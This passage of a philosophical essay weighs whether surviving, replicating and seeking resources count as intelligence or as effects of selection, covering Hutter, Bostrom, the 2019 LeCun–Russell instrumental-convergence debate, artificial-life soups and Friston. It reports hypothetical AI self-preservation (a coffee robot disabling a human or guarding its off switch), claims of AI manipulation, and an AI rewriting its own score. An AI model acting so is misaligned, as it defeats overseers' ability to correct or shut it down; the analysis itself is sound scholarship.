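$$\frac{1}{99}\left(\frac{1.10}{1.05}\right)^{n} = 1, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln(1.10/1.05)} \approx 98.8$$

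So resource-seekers pass half the population in generation 99. The table follows them in a world with room for exactly 10,000 programs.

| Generation | Resource-seekers' share | Number of other programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9,900 |
| 50 | 9.4% | 9,063 |
| 99 | 50.3% | 4,974 |
| 150 | 91.6% | 845 |
| 198 | 99.0% | 98 |

If resources were unlimited, the other programs would be about 125 times as numerous after 99 generations as at the start. They would be in the minority by then, as in the table, but they would not be dying out. Their number shrinks along with their share only because resources are limited.

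The argument also depends on reliable inheritance. If one in twenty of the resource-seekers' copies lacked the goal, the resource-seekers would grow by only 4.5% a generation (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045), less than the others' 5%, and their share would fall. Omohundro's claim that agents protect their goals, and so try to pass them on intact, would support Hutter's argument on this point.

The second step is the most doubtful. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, a program whose goal is to compose music also has a reason to gather resources, because they let it compose more. It might gather them as fast as a program with no other goal. Selection would then favor neither program, and the musical goal could survive. The resource-seekers have an advantage only if the other programs use some of their resources on their goals during the competition. For example, the programs that grow at 5% might gain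 10% and use half of that for music. A program could avoid this disadvantage by putting off all its music until the competition was over, but it would have to pass on an unused goal through hundreds of generations, and a copy that lost the goal by accident would compete just as well.

Hutter's argument therefore better supports the claim that competition favours *acquiring* resources than the claim that it favours wanting them for their own sake. It accounts fairly directly for gaining power and turning matter into computers, since both bring in resources. Survival and replication enter at the third step, where winning means surviving and replicating. The argument gives no reason to expect programs to search for the meaning of life.

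### Bacteria and a world with one inhabitant

Hutter calls the ability to survive and replicate a key trait of intelligence in worlds that evolution has shaped. But he says this ability is not enough, because bacteria are very good at both without being very intelligent.

A strain of bacteria that absorbs sugar slightly faster than its neighbours can also spread without wanting sugar. With the same relative advantage as the resource-seekers and a new generation every half hour, it would go from 1% to half of the bacteria in a dish in about two days. The resource-seeking programs in Hutter's world might be very intelligent, but they would spread for the same reason as the bacteria.

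The other qualification concerns worlds without competition. Hutter imagines one with a single inhabitant, or a society so closely regulated that it resembles one organism, as a beehive does. He thinks such worlds could be more peaceful, and that intelligence "would have to be defined quite differently" in them. He doesn't say how, and the rest of his paper deals only with worlds under evolutionary pressure.

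Selection cannot act in a world with one inhabitant. The covariance in the Price equation is zero there, so no trait can spread at another's expense. But it is less clear why intelligence would need a new definition. Legg and Hutter's own definition doesn't mention rivals, and a castaway alone on an island can be better or worse at building a shelter. Success against competitors, however, can't serve as a sign of intelligence in a world without them.

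### What competition might remove

Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* gives a darker version of the argument. It describes two futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation while eliminating everything people care about. Both futures conflict with the assumption, which people sometimes make, that evolution leads towards more complex and more valuable forms of life.

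Both scenarios involve minds that run as software. In one, people hand over more and more of their thinking to standard modules that do each task better than they can, and those who refuse fall behind. Someone might first buy a module for arithmetic and eventually buy one for making plans. If the modules aren't conscious, the result could be a rich and busy economy in which nobody experiences anything.

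The other future is about play, art, humour and love. Bostrom suggests that some of these spread in humans partly as displays that are hard to fake. A good dancer, for instance, proves that she is healthy and has energy to spare. If future minds could prove their abilities with less effort, minds that still spent time dancing would lose ground to minds that worked all day. The dancing minds would be like the 5% group in the table above.

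Bostrom presents these as possibilities and doesn't claim they are likely. His remedy is global coordination that changes which kinds of agent prosper, for example by making it profitable to do things that people value. That would require something close to Hutter's world with a single inhabitant, since any group outside the arrangement could outgrow the rest. Intelligence doesn't decline in either of Bostrom's futures. The outsourcers and the tireless workers may be better than we are at achieving their goals, so selection can favour intelligence while removing what people wanted it for.

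### The drive to dominate as a legacy of evolution

If competition produces the desire for resources and power, a mind that has never had to compete may lack it. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), argues that people who expect clever machines to enslave them are confusing intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal itself comes from elsewhere. Human intelligence evolved through competition, so in human brains, reasoning "comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources". Pinker sees no law that requires every intelligent system to have such goals.

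This view is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Pinker infers from it that a superintelligence need not want power, but Bostrom expects one to seek power anyway, as a means to its other goals.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador used examples from animals to argue for this view in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They describe intelligence as an adaptation that, like horns, can help an animal dominate others but doesn't make it want to. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, whereas males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are intelligent too, but they live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

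The male and female elephants belong to the same species, so unless the males are much cleverer, intelligence cannot explain why only they fight for rank. But the females also evolved, so selection doesn't always produce a drive to dominate. It does so where dominance brings more offspring. The comparison is not evidence about self-preservation, since female elephants avoid being killed just as males do.

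### The robot that fetches coffee

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected that a machine would try to survive even if it had no survival instinct. He had already told an interviewer that a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". LeCun, Zador and Russell then argued the point on Facebook in 2019, in an exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

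Russell described a small model in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human in the model has some chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the human would otherwise intervene once in a hundred times, pressing the button raises the robot's success rate from 99% to 100%. The best policy is therefore to press it, however small the chance of interference, even though nobody gave the robot any hatred, ambition or fear of death.

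Zador replied that in the real world, attacking people is dangerous. If pressing the button led other humans to stop the robot 5% of the time, its success rate would fall to 95%, and it would do better to leave the button alone. A robot powerful enough to withstand retaliation would have many gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he was trying to avoid. Zador's example supports Russell's view of where self-preservation comes from, because the robot with the force field is still protecting itself in order to fetch the coffee.

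LeCun's answer had five parts:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to survive, so its owner can turn it off.
- Only very stupid designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.
- Competent designers would also be able to add new safeguards later, as societies do with laws.
- Even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, just as a virus can kill a person.
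- A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power.

Four of these are reasons to think that humans could prevent or defeat a dangerous machine. Only the first is about whether the machine would try to preserve itself, and even if it is right, the robot has a reason to do so until the coffee arrives. How long that reason lasts depends on the goal. A robot that had to keep the office supplied with coffee every day would never stop needing to exist.

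LeCun also argued that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, because if they didn't, intelligent but solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate each other. That doesn't follow, since an orangutan that lives alone and finds its own fruit would gain little from dominating others. Its lack of interest may show only that domination is a poor means to its goals.

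Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, tried to sum up the dispute and concluded that it came down to whether people can give machines the right goals. By then, the discussion was mostly no longer about where the drives come from. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complained that nobody in the debate had asked how *probable* it is that seeking power is the best policy, given a particular environment and some beliefs about the agent's likely goals. Russell's model proves that self-preservation doesn't have to come from evolution, but one model can't establish how often other causes will produce it.

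### Organisms that maintain themselves

Heylighen gives a deeper reason for separating evolved minds from designed ones. A living thing continuously produces its own parts, including its proteins, membranes and organs. Biologists call this autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-production". The process needs a constant supply of food and energy, and the organism dies if the process stops. Things that keep the process going are therefore good for the organism and others are bad, which Heylighen takes to be the origin of all value.

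A flame also needs fuel to continue, but it does nothing to find more. Heylighen argues that the difference arose because natural selection turned the outside forces that keep a flame or a river going into an internal drive. A swimming bacterium, for example, changes direction when the concentration of food around it drops, and keeps doing so until it is heading towards the food.

He borrows the term "vicarious selector" from the psychologist Donald Campbell for the mechanisms that guide such behaviour. These mechanisms rule out a bad action before natural selection can eliminate the animal that takes it. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and a cleverer animal pulls back at the sight of a thorn bush, before it feels any pain. The mechanisms are fallible, as when a sweet fruit is poisonous. Evolution has compensated by adding more of them, and they often favour conflicting actions,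 so no single mechanism calculates what would be best overall.

Heylighen argues that language models do not maintain themselves. They are allopoietic, meaning that they produce something other than themselves, such as answers to users' questions. If a data centre loses power, the staff, not the model, restore it. People keep the models they find useful, so selection favours models that please others, and Heylighen expects flattery from them more than conquest. He also rejects the argument that they would seek self-preservation as an instrumental goal, citing the frame problem.

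In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), Tooby and Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, note that wild horses are never born with saddle-shaped humps and luggage racks. Selection builds features that help an organism or its relatives reproduce, and a hump that only made life easier for riders would not do that. If Heylighen is right, almost all of a language model's features are like that hump, because they serve only its users.

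But real saddle horses also bolt when something frightens them. Breeders have made horses more useful to people, but they started with an animal that already had a wild horse's fears. The developers of language models likewise start with human writing, and nearly all the people who wrote it wanted to stay alive. Heylighen holds that models absorb human values from that writing, and he relies on this to predict that they will behave decently. If models pick up human morals this way, they would probably pick up the human habit of self-preservation too. He would answer that a model's preferences are only imitations, with no life at stake behind them. That may well matter for whether the model has feelings, but it matters less for what the model does, because a model imitating someone who resists a shutdown could still interfere with the shutdown.

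The historian Yuval Noah Harari drew the opposite lesson from evolution at Davos in January 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), he said that four billion years of evolution had shown that anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate, and that AI agents had shown they could acquire the will to survive. The first claim is too strong, since grass has long survived without manipulation. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replies to the second in *What Does AI Want?*, arguing that a model that seems to deceive is not pursuing its own interests, just as a chatbot that declares its love is not in love. He thinks that real self-interest requires a history of copying in which the survival of some agent was at stake. He and others, such as the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, debate whether AI systems might acquire such a history.

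### Carrying out adaptations without aiming at fitness

Tooby and Cosmides insist on separating what evolution favours from what organisms want, which the argument so far has not consistently done. They call organisms "adaptation-executers", not "fitness-maximizers". Past selection built mechanisms into an organism, and those mechanisms, together with its present surroundings, cause its behaviour. Selection can't adjust what an animal does in a particular situation.

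Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman called Susan who is salting her eggs. They would ask what kind of liking for salt humans evolved, and how it suited people's needs when salt was harder to get. Someone who thought that organisms aim at fitness would instead ask how the salt increases her number of descendants. Susan likes the taste, and may go on liking it even if her doctor tells her salt is shortening her life.

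The mechanisms can include goals, but Tooby and Cosmides expect modest ones, such as staying warm or protecting one's baby. They think the goal "have as many offspring as possible" is probably impossible to build into any mind. A creature can tell fairly quickly whether it is warm, but it may take generations to see how an action affects its number of descendants. The researcher Carl Shulman made a related point in a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2016). He thinks evolution works by small adjustments, such as a stronger response to smiling, and that people too readily credit it with installing whole systems of values.

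In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue that people confuse evolution's apparent goal with the animal's own because evolution is a feedback process that seems to pursue a goal, and some animals really do pursue goals. They add that behaviour remains adaptive only to the extent that present conditions resemble those in which it evolved. This explains how humans could have a sex drive produced by selection and still invent contraception.

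For Hutter's list, this means that "evolution selects for self-replication" does not imply that any organism wants to replicate. It also complicates Hutter's prediction about the programs, because competition might leave programs that want resources or programs with many separate habits that happen to bring resources in. The second kind would be easier to satisfy or distract if conditions changed, just as a moth that navigates by the moon ends up circling a lamp.

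LeCun made a similar point about machines in the 2019 exchange. He said that developers trained the AI systems of the time in advance to optimise an objective, and that the systems then carried out their task without regard to it. Such a system relates to its training objective roughly as Susan relates to fitness. This is a better reason than the coffee robot's short errand for doubting that a trained machine will pursue one goal relentlessly. It is less reassuring about whether the machine will try to preserve itself, because Susan jumps out of the way of cars even though she doesn't pursue fitness.

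### Activities that are both selected for and intelligent

The fact that evolution selected for an activity does not show that the activity is unintelligent. LeCun and Zador themselves call intelligence an adaptation. If selection disqualified an activity, no reasoning, planning or learning that evolution had favoured in animals would count as intelligent.

Biologists have treated the eye as the model of an adaptation since Darwin, and Tooby and Cosmides point out that its function is to process information. The visual system has to determine the shapes and positions of objects from a flat pattern of light, and recognise a colour as the same at noon and at dusk, even though the light reaching the eye is quite different. They argue that selection also shaped inference and decision-making, since raising offspring depends on many judgements about food, danger and other people.

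The geneticist Richard Lewontin suggested that human thought might be a mere side effect of a larger brain, which selection had favoured for other reasons. Tooby and Cosmides reply that complex, well-organised machinery, such as the human capacity for language, doesn't arise by accident. In Sober's terms, Lewontin is proposing selection *of* human reasoning without selection *for* it. But how well an engineer reasons when designing a bridge doesn't depend on which of them is right.

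Hutter expects competition in his virtual world to make its inhabitants more intelligent until they resemble AIXI as closely as their computing resources allow. A program that plans better will get more resources, so acquiring resources would be both an intelligent activity for most of the inhabitants and one that selection favours.

The inference from selection has some force against treating an activity as proof of intelligence. Even a bacterium preserves itself, so self-preservation alone doesn't prove intelligence, but the way something preserves itself can be good evidence of a mind. A climber who grabs the rope when she slips and a climber who studies the forecast and stays at home are both protecting their lives, and selection probably helped shape both the grip and the foresight. But the grip is weak evidence of how clever the first climber is, since newborn babies grip hard too.

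## The view that surviving and replicating are themselves intelligence

A newborn baby grips a finger without knowing why, but among its ancestors, survival depended partly on how well infants held on. On the third view, the baby's grip and the climber's study of the forecast are the same kind of thing, because both use the past to prepare for the future. The main difference is that the grip took thousands of generations to acquire, while the forecast took a few minutes to read. If that is right, it makes little sense to ask whether staying alive is intelligent or merely favoured by selection.

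Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who founded Google's Paradigms of Intelligence research group, has defended this view at length. He told Cashin-Garbutt, in *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?* (2025), that evolution selects for life and intelligence in the same way, and that he was "not even sure that they're different". He bases his view partly on an experiment about how replication begins and partly on an argument that nothing can stay alive for long without predicting.

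### Self-copying programs from random ones

Researchers had evolved computer programs in earlier systems such as Tierra and Avida, but they started those systems with a handwritten program that copied itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) wanted to know whether self-copying programs would appear without a handwritten one to start from. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. A byte can have 256 values, and in their main programming language only ten of these are instructions, such as "copy this byte over there" or "go back to the start of the loop". The computer skips nearly all the others.

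In each round, the computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair into one string of 128 bytes, runs the string for a limited number of steps and splits it back into two programs. The instructions and the data they act on share the same string, so a running program can overwrite itself or its partner. A few bytes also mutate at random, but nobody scores the programs or removes the bad ones.

Self-copying programs are hard to recognise one at a time, so the researchers looked for their effect on the whole soup. They used a measure that they call high-order entropy, which is the difference between two numbers:

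- the soup's Shannon entropy, which is high when many different byte values are about equally common
- the soup's Kolmogorov complexity per byte, which they estimated by compressing the soup with ordinary compression software

In a random soup, both numbers are close to 8 bits per byte, so the difference is about zero. If copies of a single program fill the soup, and that program uses four byte values equally often, the entropy is 2 bits per byte. But the soup compresses to almost nothing, because the software can store the program once and record that it repeats, so the difference is about 2. The researchers treated a difference of 1 or more as the sign of a takeover.

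As a second check, they gave each of the soup's 8 million bytes a label that moved with it whenever a program copied it. Without a takeover, the number of different labels falls slowly to about 3 million. When a self-copying program spreads, the number collapses, because nearly every byte then descends from a few originals. In one run, the researchers used the labels to trace the first self-copier to a particular program in round 2,355, although a later family of self-copiers took over the soup.

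They ran the soup 1,000 times under each of several conditions.

| Condition | Rounds | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 16,000 | 40% |
| No mutation, and pairings that follow a fixed sequence | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Ordinary run, stopped early | 128 | 0.3% |
| One handwritten self-copier added at the start | 128 | 22% |

The early-stopped runs test whether the self-copiers were there by luck from the beginning. Some early self-copiers might have died before they could spread, since even a working one took over only 22% of the time. If the 3 takeovers in 1,000 soups represent 22% of the soups that had a self-copier early on, then about 14 soups had one, far fewer than the 400 that eventually had a takeover. The researchers concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and each other.

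Some of the same researchers have since revised this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) tested single programs in *BFF* for self-copying. They ran each program beside random bytes, ran the result beside fresh random bytes, and repeated this until they had five generations. They did this several times and counted the program as a self-copier if at least 48 of its 64 bytes were reliably preserved. The interacting soup needed about 5 million tested programs to produce its first self-copier, while drawing programs at random, with every byte value equally likely, took about 29 million. But when they drew instructions half of the time, random drawing took only about 450,000, and a further small adjustment reduced this to 94,000.

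Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to *find* a self-copier, at least for someone who knows which bytes are instructions. The takeover still requires interaction, because a program can't overwrite another without interacting with it. Knierim and colleagues also cancelled any interaction that joined copied fragments into combinations above a set level of complexity. Self-copiers still appeared, but they no longer took over. This weakens a claim in Antikythera's *Origins*, a chapter of Agüera y Arcas's 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, that mergers between simpler replicators matter more than random mutation in producing new forms. He may still be right about biology, where he and his co-authors still think recombining genes is powerful, but the soup is no longer good evidence for the claim.

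In the same chapter, he suggests that life arises wherever there is computation, some randomness and enough time. One of the 2024 experiments suggests that the time needed can be very long. It used SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that can still compute anything any other computer can. No self-copier appeared in a SUBLEQ soup in billions of executions, although handwritten ones spread readily when the researchers added them. The shortest self-copier Agüera y Arcas and colleagues managed to write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. They suspect that life starts easily only where the shortest self-copier is short.

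The experiment is good evidence that replication can start without a designer, and that selection follows as soon as it does. It is much weaker evidence that replicating is intelligent. The researchers describe one self-copier step by step. It copies itself over its neighbour regardless of what the neighbour contains, and it fills the soup without sensing or predicting anything.

### Why staying alive might require prediction

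Agüera y Arcas would answer that real organisms can't survive if they ignore their surroundings. In Antikythera's *Preface* to the book, he defines life as a self-modifying computational state of matter that arises through selection for the ability to persist by growing, healing or reproducing. He defines intelligence as "the ability to model, predict, and influence one's future". He argues that each needs the other. Prediction is a kind of computation, so it needs something to run on, which he thinks life provides. Life needs prediction because an organism that can't anticipate hunger or danger won't last. He concludes that every living thing is intelligent to some degree.

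The claim that life computes comes from the mathematician John von Neumann. Around 1950, he worked out what a machine would need to build a copy of itself. One part has to follow a list of building instructions, and another has to copy the list for the offspring. Cells turned out to work this way. Ribosomes build proteins by following genetic instructions, and the enzyme DNA polymerase copies the DNA. Following such instructions involves steps like "if the next three letters are UAG, stop", which is computation in the ordinary sense.

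Antikythera's *Survival*, a later chapter, applies the claim about prediction to how the bacterium *E. coli* looks for food. *E. coli* is too small to detect a difference in sugar between the two ends of its body, and it can only swim forward or tumble into a random new direction. So it compares how often it is meeting food molecules now with how often it met them in the recent past. It tumbles less when the rate has risen and more when the rate has fallen.

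Agüera y Arcas compares this with a baseball player's batting average, which summarises past hits but matters to a manager because it predicts future ones. The length of the period matters in both cases. An average over two attempts is mostly luck, while one over a whole career hides that the player is getting old. A bacterium that counts molecules for too long swims past the food before it notices, and one that counts too briefly reacts to chance. Experiments show that bacteria adjust this trade-off to their circumstances.

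To survive, the bacterium also has to respond to its own condition, since food is more urgent when its reserves are low. Agüera y Arcas describes everything it needs to "know" as one joint probability distribution, $P(X,H,O)$, which gives the probability of each combination of what it senses outside ($X$), its hidden internal state, such as hunger ($H$), and its actions ($O$). The bacterium takes the actions that are likely according to this model, and in a surviving lineage, the likely combinations are mostly ones in which the bacterium is well fed. Its prediction that it will eat therefore helps cause it to eat. A bacterium whose model gave high probability to starving would act in ways that lead to starvation, and the model would disappear when the bacterium died.

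This account has an important advantage over Legg and Hutter's definition, which leaves open where an agent's goals come from. In a test, someone hands out rewards, but nobody does this for bacteria, and if Agüera y Arcas is right, nobody needs to. Organisms avoid states close to death because lineages that didn't avoid them died out, and this gives organisms something to pursue and a standard for judging how well they do it. Heylighen similarly describes value as arising from self-production, but Agüera y Arcas goes further and makes this the origin of intelligence itself.

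Even if every organism must predict something to survive, the argument shows only that prediction is useful for survival. People who separate the question of which activities count as intelligent from the question of which ones evolution selects for would also say this. Prediction can be necessary for surviving and still be only part of surviving.

### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has tried to derive a closer connection between survival and intelligence from physics. His free energy principle applies to anything that keeps a boundary between itself and its surroundings and stays roughly the same kind of thing over time. It holds that the inside of any such thing behaves *as if* it modeled the outside and acted to keep the model accurate.

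The argument begins with the fact that things that last spend most of their time in a limited range of states. Suppose that lizards of one species are warm 90% of the time and cold 10% of the time. Friston defines a state's surprise as the negative logarithm of its probability, so being warm has a surprise of −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, and being cold has a surprise of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. The lizard need not feel this surprise. A chilled lizard that crawls into the sun lowers its surprise, and one that never did this would soon die.

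A lizard can't easily calculate how probable its sensations are, because it would have to consider everything that might have caused them. Free energy is a related quantity that is easier to work with:

$$F = -\ln p(s) + D$$

Here $s$ is what the lizard senses, so the first term is its surprise. $D$ measures how far the lizard's implicit beliefs about the causes of $s$ are from those that follow from probability theory. $D$ is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so $F$ is never lower than the surprise. The lizard can lower $F$ through perception, by improving its beliefs, which reduces $D$, or through action, by moving somewhere warmer, which changes $s$.

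Technically, the boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of states, such as those of the skin and sense organs, that carries all the statistical connection between inside and outside. Anyone who knew these states completely would learn nothing more about the inside by studying the outside. Friston argues that if a system has such a boundary and a stable pattern of behaviour, one can rewrite the equations for its inner states so that those states appear to reduce free energy.

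An early objection to the claim that animals avoid surprise was that an animal could do so by sitting in a dark, quiet room until it died. Defenders reply that starving in the dark is very surprising for an animal of that kind, since animals that do so don't survive. This answers the objection, but only by including the animal's needs in the definition of surprise, so the claim comes close to meaning that surviving animals do what surviving animals usually do.

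Mathematicians and theoretical biologists have also questioned the derivation itself. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai found that different papers define the boundary in non-equivalent ways. They gave counterexamples to a central result in the original argument, and concluded that it doesn't justify describing the inside as drawing inferences about the outside. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Miguel Aguilera and colleagues examined some of the simplest systems to which the principle could apply. They report that its conditions held for only a narrow range of these systems, and that those had a symmetry between perception and action that is unusual in living things. Friston and his colleagues have since reformulated the argument, so these results count against particular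 versions of it, but not necessarily all of them.

Even if the derivation were sound, the words "as if" would still be a problem. A stone's internal temperature depends on the recent weather, so someone could use it to estimate how sunny the morning was. In a loose sense the stone contains a model of the weather, but the stone doesn't use it. Requiring a system to *use* its model to keep itself going would exclude the stone and include the lizard. But the stone may last much longer than the lizard, so intelligence would then depend on how a system lasts rather than on survival alone.

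### Selection as learning

One can also defend the view by arguing that the process of selection is intelligent, whether or not the individual organism is. Agüera y Arcas notes that Alan Turing described evolution as a kind of trial-and-error learning as early as 1948. When variants copy themselves faithfully, selection changes their shares of a population by a formula that closely resembles Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise the probability of a hypothesis after seeing evidence.

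$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\,w_i}{\sum_j p_j\,w_j} \qquad\qquad P(h_i \mid e) = \frac{P(h_i)\,P(e \mid h_i)}{\sum_j P(h_j)\,P(e \mid h_j)}$$

In the first formula, $p_i$ is the share of variant $i$ before selection, $p_i'$ is its share afterwards and $w_i$ is its fitness. In the second, $P(h_i)$ is the probability of hypothesis $i$ before the evidence $e$ arrives, and $P(e \mid h_i)$ is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The two formulas differ only in the names of their quantities.

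The population used earlier to illustrate the Price equation had two variants with equal shares and fitnesses of 3 and 1. Multiplying each share by its fitness gives 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and dividing by the total of 2 gives new shares of 0.75 and 0.25. The same arithmetic applies when somebody tosses a coin to choose between two bags of marbles, one three-quarters red and the other one-quarter red, and draws a red marble. Red is three times as likely from the first bag, so the probability that it was chosen rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A second red marble, drawn after replacing the first, raises it to 0.9, which is also the fitter variant's share after another generation.

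A population can therefore store information about its surroundings as a careful reasoner does, with each variant's share of the population in place of a degree of belief. Even AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest universal intelligence, revises its weights for possible environments by Bayes' rule.

But the formula also fits things that are plainly not intelligent. Suppose someone pours equal numbers of green and red balls through Sober's sorting toy, and three-quarters of the green balls and one-quarter of the red ones reach the bottom. Green balls then make up 75% of those at the bottom, so the toy has also carried out a Bayesian update. Unlike the toy and selection, AIXI also uses its revised weights to choose actions by their expected consequences.

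This lack of foresight can be disastrous. Imagine a plant with two variants, a hardy one that survives drought and a thirsty one that dies in a drought but leaves three times as many offspring in wet years. If they start out equally common, then after nine wet years the thirsty variant will be 3⁹, or 19,683, times as common as the hardy one. In a population of 10,000, the expected number of hardy plants is then about 0.5, so there may well be none left when a drought comes in the tenth year. A gardener who had read a weather forecast would have saved some hardy seeds, but selection works only through births and deaths that have already happened.

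The comparison also fails when fitness depends on the population itself. In Sober's sex-ratio example, producing daughters is an advantage only while females are scarce, so the advantage disappears as daughters become more common. By contrast, becoming more confident about which bag some marbles came from doesn't change their colour.

Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argue in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016) that evolution is nevertheless a better learner than this simple formula suggests. They point out that selection changes how organisms develop as well as which traits they have, and that networks of genes can change under selection much as neural networks change during learning. Suppose selection has repeatedly favoured animals whose left and right legs match. Development may come to link the legs, so that one mutation lengthens both. The lineage is then more likely to produce useful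 new body shapes, including some that no ancestor had. Similarly, a student who understands a method can solve problems that weren't in the textbook. This apparent foresight works only if the future has something in common with the past, but that is true of all learning. The argument is therefore a reasonable answer to the charge that selection merely stores old successes.

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant gives a more exact account of what evolution can learn. He treats an organism as following a rule that assigns a response to each set of conditions, and asks which rules a population could evolve with realistic numbers of generations and individuals. In this theory, evolution is a restricted form of machine learning, because a variant's fitness reflects only how well its rule works overall, not which responses were mistakes. Under suitable assumptions, a population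 can evolve a rule such as "respond only when all of these conditions are present", but it cannot efficiently evolve "respond when an odd number of these conditions are present", because a rule that is nearly right about which conditions to count may do no better than guessing. A learner given a list of examples with their correct answers could work out that second rule with ordinary algebra.

Selection therefore learns, in a mathematically precise sense. But Valiant's results also show why proponents of the third view shouldn't equate evolution's learning with an animal's. An animal that remembers individual events can discover things that its lineage could not discover by selection in any reasonable time.

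### Whether intelligence can last without selection

Telmo Menezes, a computer scientist in Berlin, sees another way that intelligence depends on evolution. In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016), he accepts that people can design intelligent machines but argues that a sufficiently intelligent one would stop doing anything useful unless it was under evolutionary pressure.

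Menezes gives the example of a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles. A machine gets 100 points for putting the tiles in order and loses one point for each move, so solving the puzzle in two moves scores 98. If the machine can also rewrite the program that calculates its score, it can make the score infinite however the tiles are arranged. After that, it has no reason to move them. He argues that safeguards would only delay this, because a machine much more intelligent than its designers would find a way around them.

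He argues that evolved creatures are different because any that became satisfied with doing nothing would be replaced by others that kept going. Whatever they seem to want, their goals ultimately come down to persistence. He concludes from this that good safeguards might make a designed machine *more* dangerous, since they give it more time to start an evolutionary process before it finds the easy way to a perfect score.

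The argument's weak point is its assumption about which scoring rule the machine uses to evaluate the change. Under the original rule, spending one step rewriting the program and leaving the tiles unsorted scores −1, while solving the puzzle scores 98. A machine whose goal is to sort the tiles would therefore reject the change, for the same reason that Omohundro's chess robot would reject a switch to draughts. The change would be acceptable only to a machine whose goal is to get a high number from its scoring program. Menezes's argument works for that kind of machine, but he gives no reason to think every designed intelligence must be of that kind.

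Menezes's claim about evolved goals is also too strong. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of Susan, who likes salt even though it may be shortening her life. She isn't aiming at persistence, whatever process gave her the taste. And if Menezes were right about everything else, he would have shown only that lasting intelligence needs selection. That wouldn't make selection the same thing as intelligence, just as oxygen isn't fire even though fire needs it. Intelligence also doesn't have to last. A machine that solved a hard problem on Monday and did nothing afterwards would still have been intelligent on Monday.

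### Bacteria, viruses and other things that last

Hutter argued that surviving and replicating are not enough for intelligence, because bacteria do both so well. Agüera y Arcas can reply that bacteria are intelligent, only less so than people, and there is evidence for this. *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) reports that researchers have demonstrated learning and decision-making in a wide variety of systems without brains. When *E. coli* looks for sugar, it compares present conditions with past ones and acts on the result, which is a simple version of something people do.

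Viruses are a harder case for Agüera y Arcas. A virus particle outside a cell has no metabolism of its own and drifts until it touches a cell that its surface proteins fit. Nothing inside it estimates where the next cell might be. Yet he says that viruses are at least as old as the last common ancestor of all living cells, so they have survived and replicated for as long as anything alive today. He says he didn't design his definitions to settle whether viruses are alive, but anyone who holds his view still has to say whether they are intelligent. If viruses have no intelligence, surviving and replicating don't require it. If they have some because their proteins fit the cell so well, then a key is intelligent because it fits a lock. It is more natural to credit whatever produced the fit, which for the key is a locksmith and for the virus is a long process of selection.

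The view doesn't have to treat everything that lasts as intelligent. Some zircon crystals in Western Australia are 4.4 billion years old, but they don't grow, heal or reproduce to keep existing, so they fail Agüera y Arcas's definition of life. But he makes the distinction between living things and things that merely last harder to maintain when he describes elementary particles as early products of the same evolutionary process, on the principle that whatever persists exists. In a note, he also accepts a broad sense of "purposive", or even "alive", that includes thermostats. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature but does nothing to preserve itself, so it has a purpose without the self-preservation that was supposed to explain purpose.

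Some writers tie intelligence to replication without counting bacteria as intelligent. Bozhilov and Forgan (2018), in *The Entropy Principle, and the Influence of Sociological Pressures on SETI*, tentatively define intelligence as the process by which replicators make a radically new kind of replicator. Humans qualify because their genes built brains that created culture and technology, which also spread and compete. But the definition implies that a machine must become a replicator under natural selection to be truly intelligent. A machine that could answer any question but never copied itself would not qualify, which suggests that the definition doesn't match what most people mean by intelligence.

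The biologist Ernst Mayr held almost the opposite view. According to Philosophy Now's *The Astrobiological Cat*, he argued that if success means the survival of a line of genes, being stupid is more advantageous than being smart. Mayr may have been wrong, but his claim makes sense and can be checked against evidence. If surviving were itself intelligence, the claim would contradict itself. Defenders of the third view could reply that they are proposing a better concept, as biologists did when they stopped calling whales fish. They would then need to show that the new concept explains more than the old one.

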